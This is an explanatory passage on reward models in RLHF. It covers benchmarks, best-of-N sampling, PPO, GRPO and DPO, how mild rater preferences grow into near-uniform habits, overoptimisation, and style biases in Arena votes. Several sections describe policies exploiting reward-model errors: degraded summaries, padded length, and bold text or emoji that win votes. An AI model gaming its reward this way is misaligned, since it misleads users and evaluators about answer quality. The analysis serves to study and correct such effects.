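To test a reward model, developers hold some preference pairs out of training and count how often the model gives the preferred response the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, but the best possible accuracy is often well below 100% because raters disagree. When raters split 70 to 30, even a perfect model can match a randomly chosen rater only 70% of the time. An accuracy of 70% may therefore be close to the maximum for ordinary human votes, but it is far below the maximum for pairs with a checkable answer.

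RewardBench 2 replaced an older benchmark on which the best models had little room left to improve. On most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one acceptable response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. Five groups of prompts test factual accuracy, following precise instructions (such as avoiding the letter "u"), mathematics, safety and staying on topic. Prompts in the sixth group have several right answers. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, for example, a good reward model scores "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above a wrong answer. The best model that Malik and colleagues tested scored 84.1% overall, but on the factual prompts it gave its top score to an inaccurate response about 15% of the time. None of the six groups tests whether the tone suits the reader.

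RM-Bench tests more directly whether style can outweigh substance. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that the benchmark uses deliberate errors and superficial polish to detect reward models that score responses by appearance. The correct response has the more polished style in easy pairs, while the wrong response does in hard pairs.

The results below are for two Skywork reward models of the same size. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the first two rows, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces the RM-Bench results. The Arena votes come from Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark with 16,038 pairs that Arena users judged.

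| Test | Guessing | Skywork 8B (2024) | Skywork V2 8B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 25% | 71.8% | 78.2% |
| Arena votes | 50% | 62.2% | 70.6% |
| RM-Bench, easy | 50% | 70.5% | 91.9% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 50% | 49.3% | 70.1% |

The newer model here is the one used in Rufus-Air. It does better than the older one on every test, but its accuracy still falls by more than 20 points when the wrong answer is more polished. A different V2 model, trained on a collection of 40 million preference pairs, scores 97.6% on the easy pairs and 93.5% on the hard ones. Scoring answers with a single number therefore doesn't have to make a model this sensitive to polish.

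Some benchmarks are more specialised. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers legal questions, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual tastes. *PRMB* (2026), which covers counselling conversations, is closer to the health example. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.70 with how closely the responses those models selected resembled real counsellors' responses, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The advantage is small, and similarity to a counsellor's wording is only a rough sign that a response helped someone.

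### Do better reward models train better assistants?

The most direct way to evaluate a reward model is to train an assistant with it and ask people to judge the results. Frick, Li and colleagues did this for nine reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), while developing Preference Proxy Evaluations. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with another whose rank was chosen at random. They then trained a copy of Llama on each set of pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not need a separate reinforcement learning stage.

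The researchers put the nine trained models and three unmodified Llama models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes. The best trained model scored 1216 and the original Llama scored 1178, a gap that corresponds to the trained model winning about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. One of these four was trained with the largest reward model in the experiment, which had 340 billion parameters.

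The researchers then checked which cheaper tests would have predicted these results. Accuracy on individual human preference pairs was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. Reward models that ranked higher on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse assistants. A reward model's scores on its weakest prompt categories predicted the outcome better than its average score did, perhaps because training can exploit any weak spot.

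With only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also found the best predictor by trying many measures on the same nine results. The votes partly reflect voters' taste in style. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, accuracy on human preferences became slightly less predictive, while accuracy on questions with checkable answers predicted the scores as well as before.

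Malik and colleagues tested more reward models and found that how well benchmark scores predict performance depends on how developers use the models. In best-of-N sampling, where the reward model scores several responses and the highest-scoring one is kept, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance across 113 reward models. They also tested 17 reward models in reinforcement learning. Very weak ones gave poor results, but those scoring between about 50% and 68% on the benchmark trained similarly good assistants. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they came from a different starting model than the assistant. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for successful reinforcement learning but not sufficient.

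### What good held-out accuracy leaves unknown

A held-out test built from human ratings contains the same kinds of mistakes as the training data. If raters favor a gently worded answer because they miss a wrong figure in it, a reward model has to rate that answer higher to do well on the test. The test can show how well the model predicts raters' choices, but it can't show whether those choices were right.

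Accuracy also depends only on which response scores higher. A lead of 0.1 counts the same as a lead of 5, although the size of the lead matters in reinforcement learning. A single score also doesn't show how much raters disagreed. Wang, He and colleagues examined repeated ratings from HelpSteer2 and found that 43% of responses had helpfulness scores at least two points apart on the 0-to-4 scale. They built a reward model that outputs a range of plausible scores. On one benchmark, its accuracy was 80.8% on all helpfulness pairs and 88.1% after the 30% with the least certain predictions were excluded.

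A reward model can also choose the right response for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two reward models that explain their verdicts in writing. They were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, for example). But when the researchers used each one to train the same assistant, the assistant kept improving with Qwen3-14B and got much worse with RRM-32B, even though the reward rose steadily in both cases.

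The models' explanations suggest why. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with a reason that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one example, about someone who froze during a presentation, the reward model correctly prefers a comforting reply to a clinical one, but only because the comforting reply has a bulleted list. Training on that judgement could teach an assistant to use bulleted lists rather than to comfort people. This evidence is limited because another AI model wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them, and a model's written reason may not be what produced its verdict.

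Held-out pairs also can't cover the new kinds of response that an assistant starts to write during training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models using AI judges that either reasoned before choosing or answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, a larger AI judge rated the writer trained with the immediate judge as better. The larger judge matched Reddit voters' preferences on 79% of held-out story pairs. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The reasoning and immediate judges were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the result.

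## Steering the assistant with the reward model

Developers can use best-of-N sampling, which generates several responses and returns the one the reward model scores highest, or they can train the assistant to write high-scoring responses. Only training changes the assistant itself, but either method can turn a mild preference among raters into something the assistant does almost every time.

### Picking the best of several responses

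Suppose the policy answers the question about the inherited disease gently half the time and bluntly half the time. If the reward model scores every gentle answer above every blunt one, best-of-4 sampling returns a blunt answer only when all four drafts are blunt, which happens one time in 16. The user gets a gentle answer 94% of the time.

The scores of gentle and blunt answers usually overlap more than that, because answers differ in many ways besides tone. If a random gentle answer outscores a random blunt one only 70% of the time, best-of-4 sampling raises the share of gentle answers to about two thirds.

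*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes best-of-N as widely used. The method needs no training, but each reply takes as much computation as N ordinary ones. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites several projects that avoid this extra computation by fine-tuning a model to imitate the replies that best-of-N selects.

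### Reinforcement learning with PPO and GRPO

OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeats five steps:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model gives each response a score, *r*.
3. The algorithm subtracts a penalty, β log(π/π₀), where π is the current policy's probability of writing that response and π₀ is the starting policy's. A response that has become more likely since the start loses some reward, and one that has become less likely gains some.
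4. Another network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect. The reward minus this estimate is the response's advantage.
5. The algorithm makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. It limits how far each token's probability can usefully move in one update, so that a single batch can't overhaul the policy.

The average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* explains that penalising this divergence discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of response and keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The project ran PPO on a million summaries, and training its 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days.

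Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value model. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, explain that it samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers to the health question score 0.85, 0.85, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.425. The two gentle answers get an advantage of +1 and the two blunt ones −1. A gap of 0.085 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so a slight preference can affect training as much as a strong one. Some developers, including DeepSeek for its V3.2 model, leave out this division.

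### How a 70% preference becomes a habit

With a KL penalty, it is possible to calculate the policy that training would reach if it ran to its optimum:

π\*(response) = π₀(response) × exp(*r*/β) / Z

Here Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof. For two kinds of answer and a 50/50 start, a few lines are enough. Let *p* be the share of gentle answers, and let them score 0.85 more than blunt ones, the gap that corresponds to 70% of raters preferring them. Training then maximises

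0.85*p* − β[*p* log 2*p* + (1 − *p*) log 2(1 − *p*)]

The slope of this expression is 0.85 − β log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero when *p* = σ(0.85/β).

| KL coefficient β | Odds of gentle to blunt | Share of gentle answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 1/3 | 13 to 1 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 4,900 to 1 | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the assistant gives gentle answers exactly as often as raters preferred them. At β = 1/3, it gives them 93% of the time. At that point, a gentle answer gets its score of 0.85 minus a penalty of 0.21, while a blunt one gets a bonus of 0.64 because it has become rare. Both totals are 0.64, so the policy gains nothing by shifting further toward gentle answers.

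A mild majority preference can therefore become a near-uniform habit in the assistant, even if the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly. If 70% of raters prefer the gentler of two tones and the assistant can't tell which raters they are, always being gentle matches a random rater's choice 70% of the time, while mixing the tones 70/30 matches it only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). But the other 30% of raters almost never get the answer they would have chosen.

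The result also depends on the starting policy. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that even at β = 1, the tuned policy matches the raters' preferences only if the starting policy was balanced. A policy that began 90% gentle would end up 95% gentle, while one that began 20% gentle would reach 37%.

These figures are for an idealised case with two kinds of answer, a fixed score gap between them, a reward model that reproduces the raters' split, and training that reaches its optimum. In practice, training often stops early, and answers vary in many ways at once. GRPO's rescaling also changes the effective gap, so the table doesn't apply to it directly.

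Researchers describe the penalty's effect on variety in opposite ways, but their results are compatible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every response the starting policy could write keeps some probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the penalty is weak, the optimum itself is concentrated on a few responses. At β = 0.1, the blunt answer is still possible, but its probability is about 0.02%, so someone asking once almost certainly won't see it. With no penalty, the optimum is to give the top-scoring response every time, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026).

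The raters' taste for length in OpenAI's summarisation project had a similar effect. OpenAI reported that its models converged on the longest length allowed.

### Direct preference optimisation, and when developers choose each method

DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the optimal policy, rearranged to give the score:

*r* = β log(π/π₀) + a constant

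The constant doesn't affect the gap between two scores, so developers can put β log(π/π₀) into the Bradley-Terry loss where the reward model's score would go, and adjust the policy directly:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

If 70% of raters prefer the gentle answer and training fits that split, DPO at β = 0.1 also produces the gentle answer over 99.9% of the time, so leaving out the reward model doesn't remove the amplification. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* adds that DPO's implied score is unreliable for responses the starting policy rarely writes.

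Best-of-N suits developers who can't retrain the model or who want a quick test of a reward model. DPO needs the least compute to train on ratings, since it uses only a set of response pairs, the policy and a frozen copy of the starting policy. But it learns from a fixed set of responses, which may stop resembling the policy's own as training goes on. PPO and GRPO score new responses throughout training, and they can use any numerical signal, such as whether an arithmetic answer is correct. GRPO saves the memory that a value model would need, but it has to generate several responses to every prompt.

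Developers also combine methods. Olmo 3, a family of models with public weights and data, goes through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on 200,000 to 260,000 pairs, then a form of GRPO with checkable rewards and no KL penalty (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*).

### Pushing the score too far

A reward model is sometimes wrong about what raters prefer, and a policy trained to raise its score will learn to exploit some of those mistakes. Past a certain point, the score keeps rising while people rate the responses lower, which is called overoptimisation.

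"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) describes an experiment in which raters compared human-written summaries with those from policies trained with different KL coefficients. A little optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. In one sample, a 28-year-old had asked Reddit whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The overoptimised summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended in profanity.

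A reward model still did better than a simple formula. When the researchers used best-of-N to maximise ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model.

Human ratings are too expensive for mapping this effect in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of them, and then they optimised policies against the small models while tracking the gold score. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed the curve

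gain = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues proposed the curve from data up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log *d* in place of the second *d*.

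Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. At any distance, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

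Selection is part of the explanation. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so choosing the highest-scoring responses favors both quality and error. If the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of any gain in score is, on average, error. Real quality would then rise more slowly than the score, but it wouldn't fall. The fall must have another cause, such as errors that grow as responses become less like those in the training data.

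The same pattern appears when answers can be checked directly, without a gold reward model standing in for human raters. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, best-of-N accuracy rises and then falls as N grows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO-type methods well, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Smaller models, and those kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not fix the overoptimisation.

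Collecting more ratings improves results, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the N, up to 8,192, that gave the best gold score. The best achievable gain in gold score grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 25%. Their theory also implies that developers should let the policy's KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. The exact curve is still uncertain, since plain log M fitted the smallest model's results almost as well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for √(log M)). Aouad and colleagues say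 the results still need to be tested with human preferences and actual policy training.

In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeating the cycle of rating and training also reduced overoptimisation with each round, though the improvement levelled off after three.

Overoptimisation often shows in the tone and style of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists repetitive, overly verbose and stylistically exaggerated responses as typical signs. In the health example, a reward model trained only on answers with ordinary amounts of sympathy might give a higher score for a third consoling sentence, and a higher one still for a fourth, because no rater judged an answer with that many.

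### Familiar wording and loss of variety

Raters may also favour text simply because it sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this "typicality bias" and argue that it makes assistants repeat themselves. They took 6,874 pairs of responses from the original HelpSteer dataset in which both responses had the same correctness rating. They then measured how predictable each response was to two large language models that had been through pretraining only, and modelled the helpfulness rating as

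*r* = true quality + α log π₀

where π₀ is the pretrained model's probability for the response. A positive α means that raters reward predictable text. The estimates were 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other, each give or take 0.07.

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy raises π₀ to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the starting policy produces one 60% of the time and the other 40%. With α = 0.57, the more familiar joke's share rises to 65% at β = 1 and to 94% at β = 0.1. The same would apply to equally kind ways of opening the health answer, so a stock phrase of sympathy could displace the alternatives.

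Those shares only illustrate the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average predictability per token, but the formula uses the probability of the whole response, so their estimate can't be used in it directly. Matching pairs on correctness also doesn't remove other differences between the responses. For example, predictable text may be clearer, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it.

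Much of the lost variety seems recoverable. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues asked models for five jokes, each with its probability, instead of one. On creative writing, this raised a measure of variety in meaning by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes 1.83 when the model wrote them one at a time and 3.01 with the new prompt.

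However, the probabilities may contribute little. In the same study, asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93, although asking for probabilities had a larger advantage for poems (2.39 against 2.07) and stories (3.06 against 2.76). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once.

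Ratings aren't the only cause of sameness in responses, and they weren't the main one in Olmo 3. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks after each stage of training and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The Think version of the model reasons before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly.

| Change in variety, as a share of the pretrained model's | Think | Instruct |
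|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

Think learned from example responses by only two other models, which probably explains its steep early loss. These figures don't isolate the effect of human ratings, since some of the preference pairs came from an AI judge and the reinforcement learning used checkable rewards. Not all of the loss is harmful. Some of it comes from removing wrong answers, and an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, although the stories had become much more alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models start out more varied than their target, and that fine-tuning can correct both too much and too little variety.

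### Adding up several rewards

DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs and another for safety on responses to 106,000 prompts, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The helpfulness pairs came from another DeepSeek model's judgements. The usual way to combine signals is a weighted sum:

total reward = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

Changing one weight can change the tone even if the signal has nothing to do with tone. Suppose the assistant writes either a gentle answer without the one-in-five figure or a blunt answer with it. Raters' preferences give the gentle answer a lead of 0.85, and a separate check gives 1 point for stating the figure. With a weight of 1 on the ratings and *w* on the check, the gentle answer leads by 0.85 − *w*. From a 50/50 start with β = 1/3:

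| Weight on the check | Lead of the gentle answer | Share of gentle answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 74% |
| 1 | −0.15 | 39% |

Doubling the weight on the check from 0.5 to 1 makes a mostly gentle assistant mostly blunt, even though the ratings and the reward model stay the same. Adding a signal that favours agreeable answers can have the opposite effect, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT in April 2025. A gentle answer that included the figure would avoid the trade-off.

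Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, a model often pursues the easy one regardless of how the rewards are weighted. For example, an assistant can learn to add a sympathetic sentence sooner than it can learn to get medical statistics right. Summing rewards before GRPO rescales them also discards information. If GRPO compares two responses on two pass-or-fail rewards and one response fails both, the other gets the same advantage whether it passes one or both.

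Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, rescales each reward separately before adding them together, and outperformed GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO is still a form of weighting, so conflicting rewards can pull the policy in opposite directions.

Developers can instead make the easy reward conditional on the hard one. Liu and colleagues report that this was better at getting models to prioritize the hard reward than giving it a larger weight. In the health example, the assistant would earn its reward for gentleness only if the answer also gave the correct risk. The gentle answer without the figure would then earn nothing, and the blunt answer with the figure would outscore it at any positive weight on the check.

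## Length, lists, bold text and emoji

Length and layout are the easiest parts of an assistant's style to study, because a program can count words, headings and emoji without judging the content. Arena, a public site where people vote on AI responses, has a large record of votes and responses, so researchers can check which layouts tend to win.

### How Arena controls for style

In August 2024, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high on the site and Anthropic's Claude models surprisingly low. LMSYS, the research group that then ran it, suspected that voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes a correction called style control, which extends the Bradley-Terry model behind the rankings:

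1. Start from the ordinary ranking, in which each model has a strength β and P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B).
2. For each vote, measure how far the two responses differ in length, headings, bold passages and lists. Each difference is a proportion, (A − B)/(A + B). Twenty extra tokens therefore count for a lot between responses of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) and for little between responses of 500 and 520 (0.02).
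3. Rescale each difference so that one unit is a typical difference (one standard deviation).
4. Add the four differences to the formula, each with its own coefficient γ, and fit all the βs and γs to the votes together.
5. Rank the models by their new strengths.

The regression can separate a model's strength from its wordiness because the same model writes longer responses in some votes than in others.

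The last column converts each coefficient into the probability that a response with one standard deviation more of the feature wins a vote against a response from an equally strong model.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% |
| Headings | 0.024 | 50.6% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% |

Length has by far the largest coefficient. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

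Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival, and its responses are usually one standard deviation longer. Its lead in log-odds is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Length accounts for 0.25 of that. Without the length advantage, its lead would be 0.16, and it would win only 54% of votes.

With all four controls applied, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th, while the top two models did not move. LMSYS also says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall table ranks that model 6th both before and after.

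Formatting can greatly affect an individual model's rank even though its coefficients are small, because a coefficient gives the effect of a typical difference and some models format much more or less than their rivals. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus up only two places, to 14th, but controlling for formatting alone moved it up to 8th.

### Current practice and newer votes

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, reported that the style coefficients had stayed fairly stable over time. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so in August 2025 the site made the ranking without style control the default for search. In May 2026 it added corrections for bias towards the response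 on the left and towards models from the same company as the earlier replies in a conversation.

Users of other voting sites show similar preferences. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers comparisons that users made during their own chats. A response 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth.

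The newest analysis, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), covers 116 models and uses about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. It adds measures of vocabulary and sentence structure to the regression, and counts only the text that a user could see when voting.

When the regression included all the variables, a response with one standard deviation more bold text had a 52.6% chance of winning an otherwise even vote, and a response one standard deviation longer had a 52.0% chance. Lists had no clear effect of their own. Varied vocabulary had a larger effect, at 53.9%. Zilinskas and colleagues measured length differently from Arena, and their vocabulary measures overlap with length, so these figures don't show that French voters care less about length than Arena's voters do.

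Bold text seemed to matter more for health questions. In a simpler regression on formatting alone, it gave a response a 57.6% chance of winning on health topics, compared with 55.0% across all topics. The estimate for requests for advice was also high, but Zilinskas and colleagues sorted requests by keyword and treat that result as exploratory.

The preference for bold text was much weaker in longer conversations. Bold text gave a response a 53.7% chance of winning when people voted after one exchange and 50.8% when they voted after several. Headings and bold text may help people most when they have little else to judge a response by. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the site, suggests that some users may not read both responses carefully and may vote on length, tone or formatting instead.

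### What human raters and AI judges favour

Length was the first of these preferences to attract much attention. Singhal and colleagues studied the link between length and RLHF in 2023, and researchers soon treated needlessly long answers as a standard example of a policy exploiting its reward model. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 to judge responses, later added a correction for length.

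Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) also looked at other formats in *From Lists to Emojis*. They first compared preferred and rejected responses in several datasets. The human preferences below come from Chatbot Arena users, and GPT-4's come from AlpacaEval.

| | Humans: preferred | Humans: rejected | GPT-4: preferred | GPT-4: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (words) | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
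| Contains bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Contains a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Contains emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Human raters and GPT-4 both favoured length, bold text and lists. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's preferences were generally stronger and that only GPT-4 favoured emoji. But the humans and GPT-4 judged different responses, and the preferred ones may have been better in other ways.

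The second test controlled for other differences between responses, though only for AI judges. The researchers removed a format from responses that contained it, producing 200 otherwise identical pairs per format. A judge that ignored the format would choose the formatted version 50% of the time, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Judge | Bold text | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
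| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |

All five reward models strongly favoured bold text, but their scoring of emoji varied, and FsfairX penalised them heavily. ArmoRM was almost neutral on lists, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its scoring several qualities of the content separately. Some of the preference for lists may be reasonable, since an answer written around a list can read badly without it. The preference for bold text is harder to defend this way, because removing the markup leaves every word in place.

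### How a few hundred pairs can implant a preference

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They started with preference pairs from a public dataset, UltraFeedback, and deleted every response containing the format being tested. A reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time and bold text 57.5%. They then added a few pairs in which the two responses were identical except that the preferred one had the format.

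When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the reward model chose lists 71.5% of the time. At 0.7%, it chose lists 77.5% of the time and bold text 88% of the time. The full dataset had about 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs.

This small number of pairs was enough because nothing in the rest of the data contradicted them. In every pair that could teach the reward model about bold text, the bold version won, so training could keep widening the score gap. Ordinary datasets also contain pairs in which the plainer response won, so a similar share of biased pairs would probably have less effect. The experiment is most relevant to rare formats. If only a few hundred pairs differ in their use of emoji, a few raters who like emoji could determine how the reward model scores them.

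The preference then spread to the policy. After Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama model with DPO, using scores from these reward models, it used more bold text and lists. Even the reward model trained without the extra pairs had this effect. A policy can usually add a list more easily than it can improve an answer. PPO and a repeated form of DPO, which both score the policy's new responses during training, increased the formatting more than a single round of DPO did.

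Lambert's *Beyond "Just Style"* gives an example of how preference training changes formatting. Before this training, Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, explained RLHF in four plain paragraphs. Afterwards, it used five numbered points with bold labels, followed by two more lists under bold headings, even though the training method included a control on length. Lambert judges that the two answers contain similar information.

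### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta launched its Llama 4 models, and Maverick, one of them, ranked second on Chatbot Arena. The version on the site wrote long answers full of emoji. It ranked fifth with style control, which adjusts scores for length and formatting.

It was also not the version Meta had released for download. In a response reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, the site said Meta should have made clear that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was a custom model optimised for human preference. The site published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could read the answers, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to change its rules.

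Style control may have understated how much the experimental Maverick gained from its manner, because the four features it adjusts for don't include emoji or cheerfulness. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that the model was among those that dropped when the site's researchers controlled for these as well.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out the rules as of April 2026. The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use. A developer that wants a model ranked shortly before its release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model to the public, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs. If people voted on a model before its release, its score stays "preliminary" until it has enough new votes.

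These rules should prevent a repeat of the mismatch, but developers can still tune a model to please voters. They may still test several unreleased variants anonymously and see the results in private. If they then release the variant that voters liked most, they are in effect doing best-of-N sampling, but choosing among whole models instead of single responses.

### When length is a merit

Longer and more structured answers are often better, and voters who prefer them may be right. Lambert argues that style is closely tied to the information a text conveys, and that making a model more enjoyable to use has value in itself. Lambert's examples include Starling Beta, a 2024 model that rose ten places on Chatbot Arena after training with a reward model and PPO. Its answers got longer, but Lambert thinks the extra length helped readers.

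Whether a longer response is better depends on what the extra words contain. Response A in the health example gives the one-in-five figure and stops soon after. Another sixty words about what a test could show would tell the reader something new, but sixty words repeating that the situation must be worrying would add nothing after the first sentence or so. Style control adjusts for both additions equally because they make the response longer by the same amount.

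The French votes fit the idea that extra length often adds information at first and becomes padding later. When Zilinskas and colleagues split the votes by answer length, an extra standard deviation of length gave an answer a 59% chance of winning among shorter answers and 51.5% among longer ones.

Raters don't always favour longer responses. For *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence, people compared short role-play responses using detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. They chose the longer response in only 51% of comparisons. The short responses, the criteria and the justifications could each have contributed to this.

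### What a regression on votes can't show

Suppose voters ignored length and always chose the response that made more useful points. If each point takes about 50 words, the longer response would usually win, and the regression would give length a large coefficient. Style control would then rank models lower for being thorough. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, noting that explaining the reasoning behind an answer can make a response both longer and better.

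In Scale AI's results, users were more likely to prefer responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may have assumed a slow model was thinking harder, but slower models may also have written better answers in ways the regression didn't measure. The coefficients for length and bold text could likewise reflect unmeasured differences in quality.

In a blog post, Liu (2026) tried to rule out quality as the reason style predicts which response wins, by looking at contests between closely matched models. If style predicted the winner only because it reflected a model's ability, it should not have done so in these contests. A regression on 11 features of style and tone could tell a random winning response from a random losing one 58.5% of the time, compared with 53% for the models' overall win rates. Liu concludes that formatting decides such contests.

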